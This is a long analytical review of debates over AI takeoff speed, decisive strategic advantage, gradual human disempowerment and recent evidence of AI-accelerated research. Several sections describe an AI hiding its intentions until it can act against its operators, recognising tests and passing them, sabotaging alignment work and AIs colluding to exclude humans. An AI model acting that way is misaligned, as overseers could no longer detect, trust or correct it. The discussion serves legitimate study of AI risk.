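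Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak. Better tools made Engelbart's team only slightly faster at making tools, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve the mind doing the redesigning. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. As long as each splitting atom caused fewer than one further split on average, the reaction levelled off whenever the team pulled out a control rod. Once the average reached 1.0006, the reaction kept doubling every two minutes. If AI has a similar threshold, Engelbart's experience below it is weak evidence of what happens above it.

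Hanson and Yudkowsky also read history differently. Hanson argued that the gains from his three precedents were shared more widely each time because knowledge leaked more easily. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the first precedent, the arrival of humans. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA, he argued, but they gained nothing from human ideas because they couldn't use them. Hanson replied that useful genes can't cross between species, whereas people can copy one another.

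Yudkowsky and Hanson then disagreed about how hard it would be for AI projects to share improvements. Yudkowsky expected a high barrier. He thought two AIs that saw the same apple would store their concepts of it in incompatible formats, and that each could improve its own code far more easily than it could adapt the improvement for an AI built differently. Hanson thought such incompatibility was typical only of a young technology, since early designs vary wildly and then converge, and developers who keep to an odd standard fall behind. He also expected an AI's ability to come mostly from accumulated knowledge, which projects can share, and much less from its basic architecture.

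Later systems support part of each view. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and most use variants of one published design, the transformer, as Hanson's account would suggest. But Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could match people at one demanding job, such as biological research, without also being able to learn many others, and a single model now works on biology, law and programming.

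Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much the AI would have to improve. Hanson put the distance from unimportance to world domination at more than 20 powers of ten. Twenty deep insights that each doubled the AI's ability would improve it about a millionfold, which he called nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, after which it would need to improve by only two to six powers of ten to reach molecular technology. Hanson's 20 doublings would be enough even for the top of that range.

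Yudkowsky argued that very fast growth could also stop competitors from sharing their methods. In one example, several states race to run human minds as software on extremely advanced computers, and one succeeds a day before the rest. Its emulated researchers think 10,000 times as fast as people, so they do about a year's work in the first hour. If that work makes them 100,000 times as fast as people, they do about 11 more years' work in the next hour. The state could publish its methods, but it would have to trust every partner not to hold back a trick of its own.

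Yudkowsky didn't expect this future, and said the lead would bring no special advantage if the first emulations ran at only a hundredth of human speed. Hanson accepted that one group could gain enormous wealth if it found the last missing piece when computers cost far less than human wages. Although they disagreed about how likely the jump was, both thought a hardware overhang would make a lead more dangerous.

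Hanson worried that talk of a winner-take-all race could cause one, since developers who expect no mercy have good reason to stop cooperating. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen with some technologies, where sharing keeps developers at a similar level. He thought AI was probably a more extreme case, in which one developer could make a single further discovery, or stop sharing, and still be able to take over.

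A slower jump would give outsiders a better chance to stop the AI. Hanson pointed out that if the AI's rise took two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping it secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. When they debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, both lost supporters to the undecided. Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and Hanson's from 40 to 33.

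### Will weaker versions already be in use?

Paul Christiano disputed the factual claim on grounds that do not depend on progress leaking between projects. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, he argued, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI would be almost as useful, so people would already be using it throughout the economy and the armed forces. Annual economic growth would pass through 30% on its way from 3% to 3,000%. The first AI that could have overpowered today's humans would then face humans equipped with AIs nearly as strong.

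In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors to superhuman AI, but not that their effects would be proportional to how close they came to it. An hour before Fermi's nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but still useless as a power source. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added fairly little to existing AI techniques, yet it played far better than the earlier trend suggested.

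Yudkowsky also did not expect useful AI to spread through the economy in time. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if regulators and factories account for most of the delay. He mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

Another threshold comes from the AI's own incentives. Suppose it wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what its actions mean. It will behave well, because they would catch it if it didn't. Once it can hide everything, it will act against them. A small increase in ability completely changes its behaviour, and the operators may have taken the earlier good behaviour as proof that the AI was safe.

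Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the gap between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so its abrupt appearance in humans is unsurprising. Engineers aim directly at usefulness, so he expected it to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in a mind's design can make it capable in many fields at once, whatever process produces the change.

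Christiano's argument is most convincing for skills such as programming, where developers can sell even slight improvements, and less convincing for the ability to evade supervision, which has no obvious market. But in Yudkowsky's example of concealment, the supervisors' ability stays fixed. If supervisors also use improving AIs, hiding everything becomes harder each year. Wide use of weaker AI would therefore help most if the people responsible for monitoring used it and could trust it.

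### A lead without a jump

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2019 that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual transition. Following Christiano, he imagined a transition like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could probably have conquered them. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead becomes a lead of between three years and about four months, which is fairly common in technology. He put the chance that a single project or AI could take over in such a world at 30% or more.

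The project could use whatever others published and add the discoveries it kept secret, so it would not need to out-research everyone else combined. Leaks might not close the gap in time. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and still needed four more years to make its own.

Christiano replied that companies sell the use of their best innovations rather than giving them away. A project that refused to sell would have less money for computing power and less access to other companies' technology. Christiano thought a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a government could support a secretive project for several years. A company might also gain control of a government by lobbying rather than fighting.

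Kokotajlo later found a mistake that critics of the essay had missed. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that the original argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 secret ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

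Faster progress therefore shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has. The *Review* compares the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but the time between them stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leading car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, that time shrinks sharply.

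Kokotajlo concluded that the original argument was wrong and that widely shared progress makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely. But Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company that advantage. A developer that could run millions of AI researchers on its own machines might reach that share quickly. Its progress would then depend much less on what the rest of the world published.

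### Several AIs at once, or a later judge

The claim that a sudden jump would leave no time for constraints is most convincing for a single AI with no rivals. If several projects jumped together, each AI would face rivals that could constrain it, but the jumps would have to be very close in time. If ability doubled every week, an AI two weeks behind would have a quarter of the leader's ability.

Yudkowsky thought that even AIs of equal power might compromise with each other, take off together and consume the biosphere. He argued that they could easily coordinate to remove slow, defenceless humans from their legal system, and that every AI would benefit. Hanson returned to his argument that AIs would not want to endanger the institutions that kept peace among them.

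That reply works best for a gradual transition, in which AIs already rely on the same courts as people. After a sudden jump, AIs would be setting up new institutions rather than preserving existing ones, and they could agree on rules that protected only one another. They might reach such an agreement more easily than people could, because they might be able to inspect one another's code to check that each meant to keep its promises. An AI with equally strong rivals would have reason not to attack them, but those rivals would protect humans only if at least one of them cared about humans or still needed their help.

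An AI might also hold back because it expected a later, stronger AI to judge its conduct. But an AI with a decisive strategic advantage could stop most rivals from being built, so only a judge it could not prevent would matter. Yudkowsky assigns trade a value of 10 and a takeover a value of 1,000. On those figures, the AI would prefer trade only if it were more than 99% sure that it would eventually lose everything if it took over.

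Sparing people after a takeover would take far less to justify. Suppose the AI seized everything but left humans 1% of it, which would reduce its gain from 1,000 to 990. If harming humans added a chance r that a later judge would take everything the AI had, it would do better to spare them when

990 > 1,000(1 − r),

which means that r need only be above 1%. This might keep people alive after a sudden jump, provided the AI believed that the judge would care how it had treated them. But they would be living on whatever the AI chose to leave them, with no court or trading partner able to make it leave more.

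## The case that the constraints fail even in a gradual transition

A gradual transition might also end with people living on whatever AIs chose to leave them. Some writers accept most of what Hanson and Grace hoped for: no sudden jump, many AIs of similar strength, and courts that keep working for decades. They still expect people to lose control, for several independent reasons. AIs could keep the legal system for themselves but exclude humans from its protection. Lawful trade could leave people unable to earn a living. Competition could reward firms and governments that stop serving people. And AIs could obey the law only until they were too strong to punish.

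### Rules that protect only AIs

Hanson and Assadi expect AIs to respect human property rights for fear of weakening their own. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), disputes this. Farmers who take eggs from their hens don't get a reputation as thieves, and their neighbours go on trading with them. In the same way, two AIs could agree to leave each other's possessions alone without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who couldn't defend it.

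Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running over a board marked with the options. The human residents have to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares don't try to predict when this arrangement would collapse or what would replace it, but they are confident that the humans would end up with almost all the power.

They expect AIs to be able to make agreements in ways that people can't. AIs might inspect one another's minds to check that a promise is sincere, or redesign themselves to make such checks easier. Two AIs might also build a third that both trust to represent their joint interests. People invited into such a deal could not design a trustworthy AI themselves, or tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them.

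Assadi replies that bargains between perfectly rational parties still fail for two reasons. Each party has private information, such as its true strength, that it can't reveal without losing an advantage, and neither can bind its future self to keep the agreement. Sharing source code might solve both problems for ordinary software, but neural networks are opaque even to themselves. If AIs built a joint enforcer, one of them could hide a back door in it, and the less sophisticated ones might not find it. So AIs would still have to judge one another partly by past conduct, including how they had treated humans.

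How much robbing humans reveals about an AI's danger to other AIs depends on how common such robbery is. Suppose that 10 AIs in every 100 would rob anyone weaker than themselves, and the other 90 would never rob an AI. If only 9 of those 90 rob humans, then 19 AIs rob humans, and 10 of the 19 would also rob weaker AIs. Robbing humans is then a clear warning sign, and an AI that does it will lose trading partners. If all 90 rob humans, an AI that does so is no more likely than any other to be a danger to AIs, and it won't lose trading partners over it.

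Either custom could therefore sustain itself, even if AIs could not read one another's minds. People can't read minds either, yet they agree on how to treat hens. Assadi's reply shows that AIs might still need property law, but not that the law would have to protect humans. The better reason for hope is that a gradual transition begins with a custom of respecting human property, and no AI would want to be among the first to break it.

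Assadi also doubts the comparison with animals. Katja Grace has argued that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning pipes, and that people don't trade with them mainly because they can't talk to them, whereas AIs and humans can talk. Human conquerors also didn't usually take everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, until 1948. But those conquerors needed the people they ruled to farm the land and pay taxes, and AIs might not need humans in this way.

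AIs that owed humans nothing might not spare them, even if doing so took very few resources. From the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so an AI collecting all the other sunlight would lose almost nothing by letting the Earth have its share. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault's ability to afford $77 is no reason to expect him to hand it over.

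The same arithmetic means that an AI would need very little reason to be generous. An added risk of about one in two billion that a later judge would take everything it had would be enough. But this holds only for an AI that already has the rest of the solar system. During the transition, almost everything an AI can use is on Earth, so it would give up far more by leaving Earth to humans.

### A wage too small to live on

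Suppose AIs do keep humans under the law's protection and never steal from them. People might still have work to sell because of comparative advantage, which means that each side produces what it gives up least to make. A lawyer benefits from hiring an accountant for the same reason.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which energy is the only cost.

| Energy needed | One hamburger | One cat video |
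|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The human gives up one hamburger to make a video, and the AI gives up four. Suppose the human trades the AI one video for two hamburgers. Both are better off, because the human gets two hamburgers for the energy that would have made one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

But the AI will never trade more than four hamburgers for a video, because it can make the video itself with the 20 joules it needs to make four hamburgers. The human uses 10,000 joules to earn hamburgers that the AI can make with at most 20. A worker who has to buy that energy from the AI can't earn enough to keep working. A person who already owns 10,000 joules would do far better to sell them, since the AI could turn them into 2,000 hamburgers. The theory is correct that trade beats working alone, but the human in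 this example is rich because they own energy, and someone with only labour to sell would starve.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about horses. The theory assumes that everyone's labour goes on existing, but it isn't always profitable to keep a horse fed. Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who says the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after railways and steam engines had taken over some of their work. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to less than two million by 1924. Clark notes that every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for its feed.

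This decline took more than 20 years, and trade went on throughout. But horses owned nothing and couldn't vote, so the comparison is better evidence about wages than about what people would do if their wages collapsed.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard model of the economy to explain how human wages could fall this far. Output is

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, A is the level of technology, and a and b measure how much labour and capital contribute. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds, which is

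wage = a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ.

If AIs can do every job, adding AIs has the same effect as adding workers. Suppose that, in a Cobb-Douglas production function, the exponent on labour is 0.6 and the exponent on capital is 0.3. They add up to less than 1 because production also needs things that investment can't increase, such as land. If AIs expand the workforce a hundredfold while capital only doubles, wages fall to about a fifth of their old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall to 63% of their old level, and a 58% improvement in technology would restore them.

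Wages could therefore rise for many years if AIs helped technology improve fast enough. Epoch AI considers this plausible but expects it to end, because technology has physical limits. Even 1% annual growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AIs makes land and energy scarcer and pushes wages down.

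Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below subsistence, people starved, the workforce shrank and wages recovered. An AI workforce wouldn't shrink when people starved, so wages could keep falling until they only just covered an AI's running costs. Epoch AI puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. Both figures are guesses, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to deal with people. The past also gives some reason for optimism, since, as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* points out, new kinds of human work seem to have appeared faster than machines replaced the old ones.

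### Living on capital

People who own enough capital don't need a wage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a paper about the loss of human influence, argues that if AIs earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, there would probably be so many of them that their wages would fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over. People could also have AIs invest for them.

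This reply applies to humans as a group, but most people own very little capital. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect that after full automation, almost everything will belong to the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the state could give everyone some capital, make them keep it invested and let them spend only the income.

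*Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, points out two assumptions behind their forecast. One is that people will keep making sensible investments when AIs are much cleverer than them. The other is that everyone will respect property claims indefinitely, however large they become.

People could lose their wealth through bad investments without noticing a swindle. Suppose the economy doubles every year but human wealth grows by only 95%, because AI advisers give people slightly bad advice or because people spend more of their returns than AIs do. After 27 years, people are tens of millions of times richer on paper, but their share of the economy has halved. If rents have kept pace with the economy, a family whose investments once covered twice its rent can now only just cover it. If this continues, the family will eventually lose its home, even though every trade was lawful and its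 accounts showed a huge profit every year.

Property rights are also only as secure as the state that enforces them. A legislature could lawfully tax human wealth away or change what counts as ownership. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) argues that economists tend to look at small gains under normal conditions, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. Its example is the United States, which gained from moving factories abroad but now relies on Chinese production even for most of its military supply chains. Humans who relied on AIs to invest their money, run their courts and defend their borders would be similarly dependent. They could be extremely rich and still have no way to resist if the AIs stopped honouring their claims.

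### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the institutions people would rely on for protection could stop serving them even if no AI tried to seize power. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But the paper considers it more important that none of these systems can run without people.

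Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn because companies need their work. If AIs replace workers, people will lose that income and companies will have less reason to make what they want. A company that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to one that lets AIs decide. Employers and students will also stop investing in skills that AIs may soon have, which will make people easier to replace.

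Culture depends on people to spread it, so a belief that destroyed the communities that held it would usually disappear with them, though harmful ideas have often flourished. AIs can write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, so an ideology hostile to humans might survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in "Sydney", an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote so much about Sydney that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's AI.

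States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need gave rulers reasons to educate their people and often to extend the vote, and it meant a dictator's troops could refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI police would depend on its citizens even less. It might also be able to predict protests and prevent them.

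Using one institution to repair another can make matters worse. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people will no longer be poor, but they will depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies can also spend some of their AI profits lobbying for rules that let them replace more people.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little influence over an economy mostly devoted to the activities of AIs. In the more severe one, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to get food. Either could happen even if each AI did exactly what its user asked at every step.

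*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* adds natural selection to this argument. It assumes that takeoff is smooth, that the first powerful AIs are reasonably kind, and that they agree to protect the Earth. AIs can still copy and modify themselves, and those that seize more resources can make more copies. Suppose restrained AIs hold 99% of AI resources and increase their holdings by 20% a year, while greedy AIs hold 1% and increase theirs by 30%. The greedy AIs will hold half of all AI resources after about 57 years. The essay's tentative guess is that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years after such a takeoff, unless the kinder AIs built permanent safeguards early enough.

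One commenter on the essay prefers to deal with problems as they arise. The commenter argues that someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could not have foreseen most of their consequences, and that trying to plan for all of them might have done more harm than good. But people could correct the mistakes of the steam age because factories still needed workers and armies still needed soldiers.

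### Would people really let this happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that these pressures could take power away from most people, but doubts that they could take it from everyone. If their AIs were trustworthy, the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states could ask those AIs where competition was leading and agree to stop before they lost control themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

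They also question whether AIs would stay only slightly misaligned for long. Developers could have millions of AI researchers work on alignment for years while the drift was under way. Alignment would improve if those researchers were honest enough to make progress, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be a hostile AI rather than a slightly misaligned one.

Kulveit replied that leaders are often more like servants of an institution than its masters. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how they are spent. AIs built to serve a government might likewise be loyal to the institution, while presidents and ministers merely approve what the AIs decide. Another commenter answered that British kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened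 to others. If that is the precedent, humans should expect an open fight.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but none that would slow it down, so in their account society slides towards disaster with no serious resistance. Jedlička thinks history makes this implausible. People act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened, as when a rumour causes a run on a healthy bank. People who expect AI to take their jobs or their vote could therefore set off major political conflict well before AI can do either.

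Human resistance is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. But resistance works best while people can still strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders, and it weakens as AIs take over their jobs. Conflict could even speed up the loss of power if a frightened government replaced unreliable police officers with AIs. Organised opposition might stop it, but would have to succeed before employers and governments no longer needed human cooperation.

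### Obedience while weak

An AI that obeys the law only because it fears punishment behaves exactly like one that would always obey, until punishment stops being a threat. Yudkowsky observes that people who seem to have no wish to rule the universe have never had the chance. Their apparent lack of ambition is weak evidence of what they would do if they had it, and the same is true of an AI.

Yudkowsky also does not expect developers to produce AIs that are naturally content with little. An AI that quickly gives up solves fewer hard problems and earns less money, so companies train for persistence. Even a lazy AI might build a more energetic one to do its work.

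To tell lasting obedience from temporary obedience, people would need to see what an AI does when it believes it could gain by breaking a rule and nobody could punish it. Years of honest bookkeeping under regular audits don't show which kind an AI has, because an AI with either kind would keep honest books. A better experiment would give the AI many similar accounts and vary the share it believes auditors check, from all of them to half, one in a hundred and none. If the AI never steals, its honesty doesn't depend on the audits, but if it begins to steal when it believes auditors check fewer accounts, its honesty was temporary.

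The experiment fails if the AI recognises it as a test. Suppose that a temporarily obedient AI recognises 90% of such tests, behaves well in those and steals in the rest. One clean result then raises the odds that an AI will stay obedient by only 11%, and it would take 22 independent clean results to raise them tenfold. The results may not be independent. If some feature shared by all the tests gives them away, clean results after the first add no evidence.

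A patient AI could also pass tests that it believed were real. Suppose that stealing now would gain it x, that people would catch it with probability c, and that getting caught would cost it a later chance p of taking something worth V. It will steal now only if

x > c·p·V.

If c is 1%, p is 10% and V is $1 trillion, it will ignore any opportunity worth less than $1 billion, so a perfect record with smaller sums would reveal nothing. An informative test would need stakes of at least that size, and nobody could safely run one with real money or real weapons.

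The alternative is to look inside the AI and find out whether the risk of punishment affects its decisions. If neural networks are hard to read, AIs will find it harder to make secret agreements with one another, as Assadi argues, but people will also find it harder to detect an AI that is biding its time. The worst case for humans is that AIs can read one another's networks but people can't.

A society can work even if many of its members obey the law only while they are weak. As long as Grace's stronger group always defended the law, an AI with this attitude would never stop obeying. But if many AIs were waiting for the same moment to rob humans, the group that should defend humans would consist of those AIs.

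### Which dangers grow with time?

Competition is more dangerous in a slower transition. In the example of greedy and restrained AIs, the greedy ones hold about 1.5% of resources after five years and half after 57 years. A transition that reached binding, enforceable limits within five years would stop them while they were still weak. But in a slower transition, people would also have more time to notice the problem and organise against it. If they did, a slow transition could be safer in this respect too.

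A fast transition makes AIs more likely to leave humans out of their rules, because people and AIs would have little time to form the working relationships that make them less distinct as groups.

A fast transition makes the early fall in wages worse, because AIs can multiply faster than anyone can build factories and railways for them to use. A slower transition would let capital catch up and give people more years to save and invest. But it would not remove the limits on land and energy, so it would only postpone the later fall in wages.

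If an AI obeys only because others could punish it, its obedience depends on how strong it is compared with them, not directly on how many years it takes to gain that strength. A slow transition would give researchers more time to learn how to read an AI's intentions, but it would also give the AI a longer record of good behaviour, which might persuade people to trust it with more power. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* judges a slow takeoff more likely to end well overall, but not safer in every way. Any added safety against temporary obedience would have to come from what researchers learned in the extra years, because a good record alone would not show that the AI would keep obeying once it could escape punishment.

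## How fast is the transition? The evidence so far

Many forecasts of a sudden transition now assume that AI will do AI research. A developer with such an AI could make progress without waiting for new chips, because better software gets more work out of existing ones. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a model to study whether this progress would speed up or fade, in work for the research organisation Forethought. The outcome in their model depends mainly on one number, r.

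### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable AI. Cumulative research effort is all the research that people and machines have put into the software. The number r is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

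So efficiency doubles whenever cumulative effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But once AI does all the research, each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, who then work through it twice as fast. The time that a doubling takes, compared with the previous one, is

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

For r = 2 this is about 0.71, so progress keeps accelerating. For r = 0.5 it is 2, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress soon becomes very slow. The table shows how long a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, would take if the first doubling took a month.

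| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 85 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 times as long | 14 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3 months |

An r of 0.9 gives a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, in little more than a year, even though people often treat r = 1 as the line between an explosion and no explosion. The speed of the first doubling matters just as much. If it took a year instead of a month, the ten doublings would take more than three years even with r = 2.

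In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing past progress with the amount of research behind it. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for image recognition, with wide margins of error. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI research as a whole, with a middle value of 1.2. They assume that fully automating the research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and that r falls as software approaches the limits of what chips can do. They think there is about a 60% chance that full automation would lead to more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would lead to more than ten years' worth.

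Both probabilities assume that AI can already do all the research. Assadi estimates a 5% to 10% risk of catastrophe with AI property rights, much of it from a rapid rise, which implies lower odds of such a rise. If a rapid rise usually led to catastrophe, Assadi could not think it much more than 10% likely. Davidson and Houlden's 20% does not directly conflict with Assadi's figure, because a developer could make ten years' progress in a year and still have close rivals.

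### Do experiments need more chips?

The model assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the speed of progress. But researchers need chips to run experiments. If a developer's machines can run 100 large experiments a month, a million new AI researchers will still have only 100 results a month to work with.

The formula can account for this objection. Suppose a 1% increase in AI researchers, with no more chips, speeds up research by only α%. Doubling the number of researchers then speeds up research by a factor of 2^α, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − α) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1/α. If α is one half, r has to be above 2. At Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2, each doubling would then take 26% longer than the one before.

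One reply is that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If each experiment needs half as much, researchers can run 200 on the same machines instead of 100. This holds if small experiments are good guides to large models, but not if researchers have to test ideas at full size, because the best models keep growing.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine whether researchers can substitute for chips, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They found that researchers could do so quite well when they measured a developer's total research computing power. When they instead measured how many experiments a developer could run at the scale of the best current models, researchers and chips were complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. The data cover too few companies and years to show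 which measure is right.

Another reply is that cleverer researchers waste fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in October 2026 with TasteVal, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, while either a human expert or an AI model decided which ones to run and what to conclude. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. They estimate that this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

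For these tasks, replacing the expert with Opus 5.5 is worth as much as 2.3 times the chips. A doubling every three months is a 16-fold gain in a year, far more than the 2.6-fold growth in the world's AI computing power. If the trend carried over to large training runs, fixed hardware would be much less of an obstacle than those who raise the objection assume. But good judgement can only remove wasted experiments, and eventually only the necessary ones will remain.

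For *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power, which suggests that they find computing power scarcer than colleagues.

### How a gradual transition turns sudden

Research can also speed up long before AI does all of it. Let h be the share of the work, measured by the time it used to take, that still needs people. If AI does the rest instantly, a project takes h times as long as before, so research runs 1/h times as fast. This upper limit rises from twofold to a hundredfold as h falls from 50% to 1%.

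Steady automation can therefore produce very uneven progress. Suppose the human share of the work halves every year. After three years, research is running at eight times its old speed and has made about ten years' worth of progress. A legislature might feel that it was coping with that, but the seventh year alone would bring 92 years' worth. This would not require a breakthrough that year, because AI would have been taking over the work at the same rate all along.

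The formula gives an upper limit on the speedup, because AI takes time too. With a human share of 1% and an AI that works ten times as fast as people, research speeds up only about ninefold. Experiments set another limit. If a fifth of the old schedule went on experiments that nobody can shorten, research can never run more than five times as fast, even without human researchers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI thinks that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of its researchers' time, and that computing power could become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

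The most direct evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview staff between August and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main conclusions. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the speed-up comes from using AI.

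Anthropic's staff felt a much larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the company's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these informal polls little weight, but the two numbers could both be right. If AI makes some of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole runs twice as fast when

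h + (1 − h)/12 = 1/2,

which makes h about 45%. On these figures, nearly half of the old schedule would consist of things that AI had not sped up at all, such as deciding what to try or waiting for a training run. If that part shrank to 20%, the same AI would make research almost four times as fast.

The doubling may be misleading because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't see much of the evidence. METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said the details were commercially sensitive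 and would show other developers how to go faster.

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI's own estimate for the industry since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher. But the industry figure already includes much of the recent progress, so it is a higher baseline than the slow years used for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (April 2026) found acceleration on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics.

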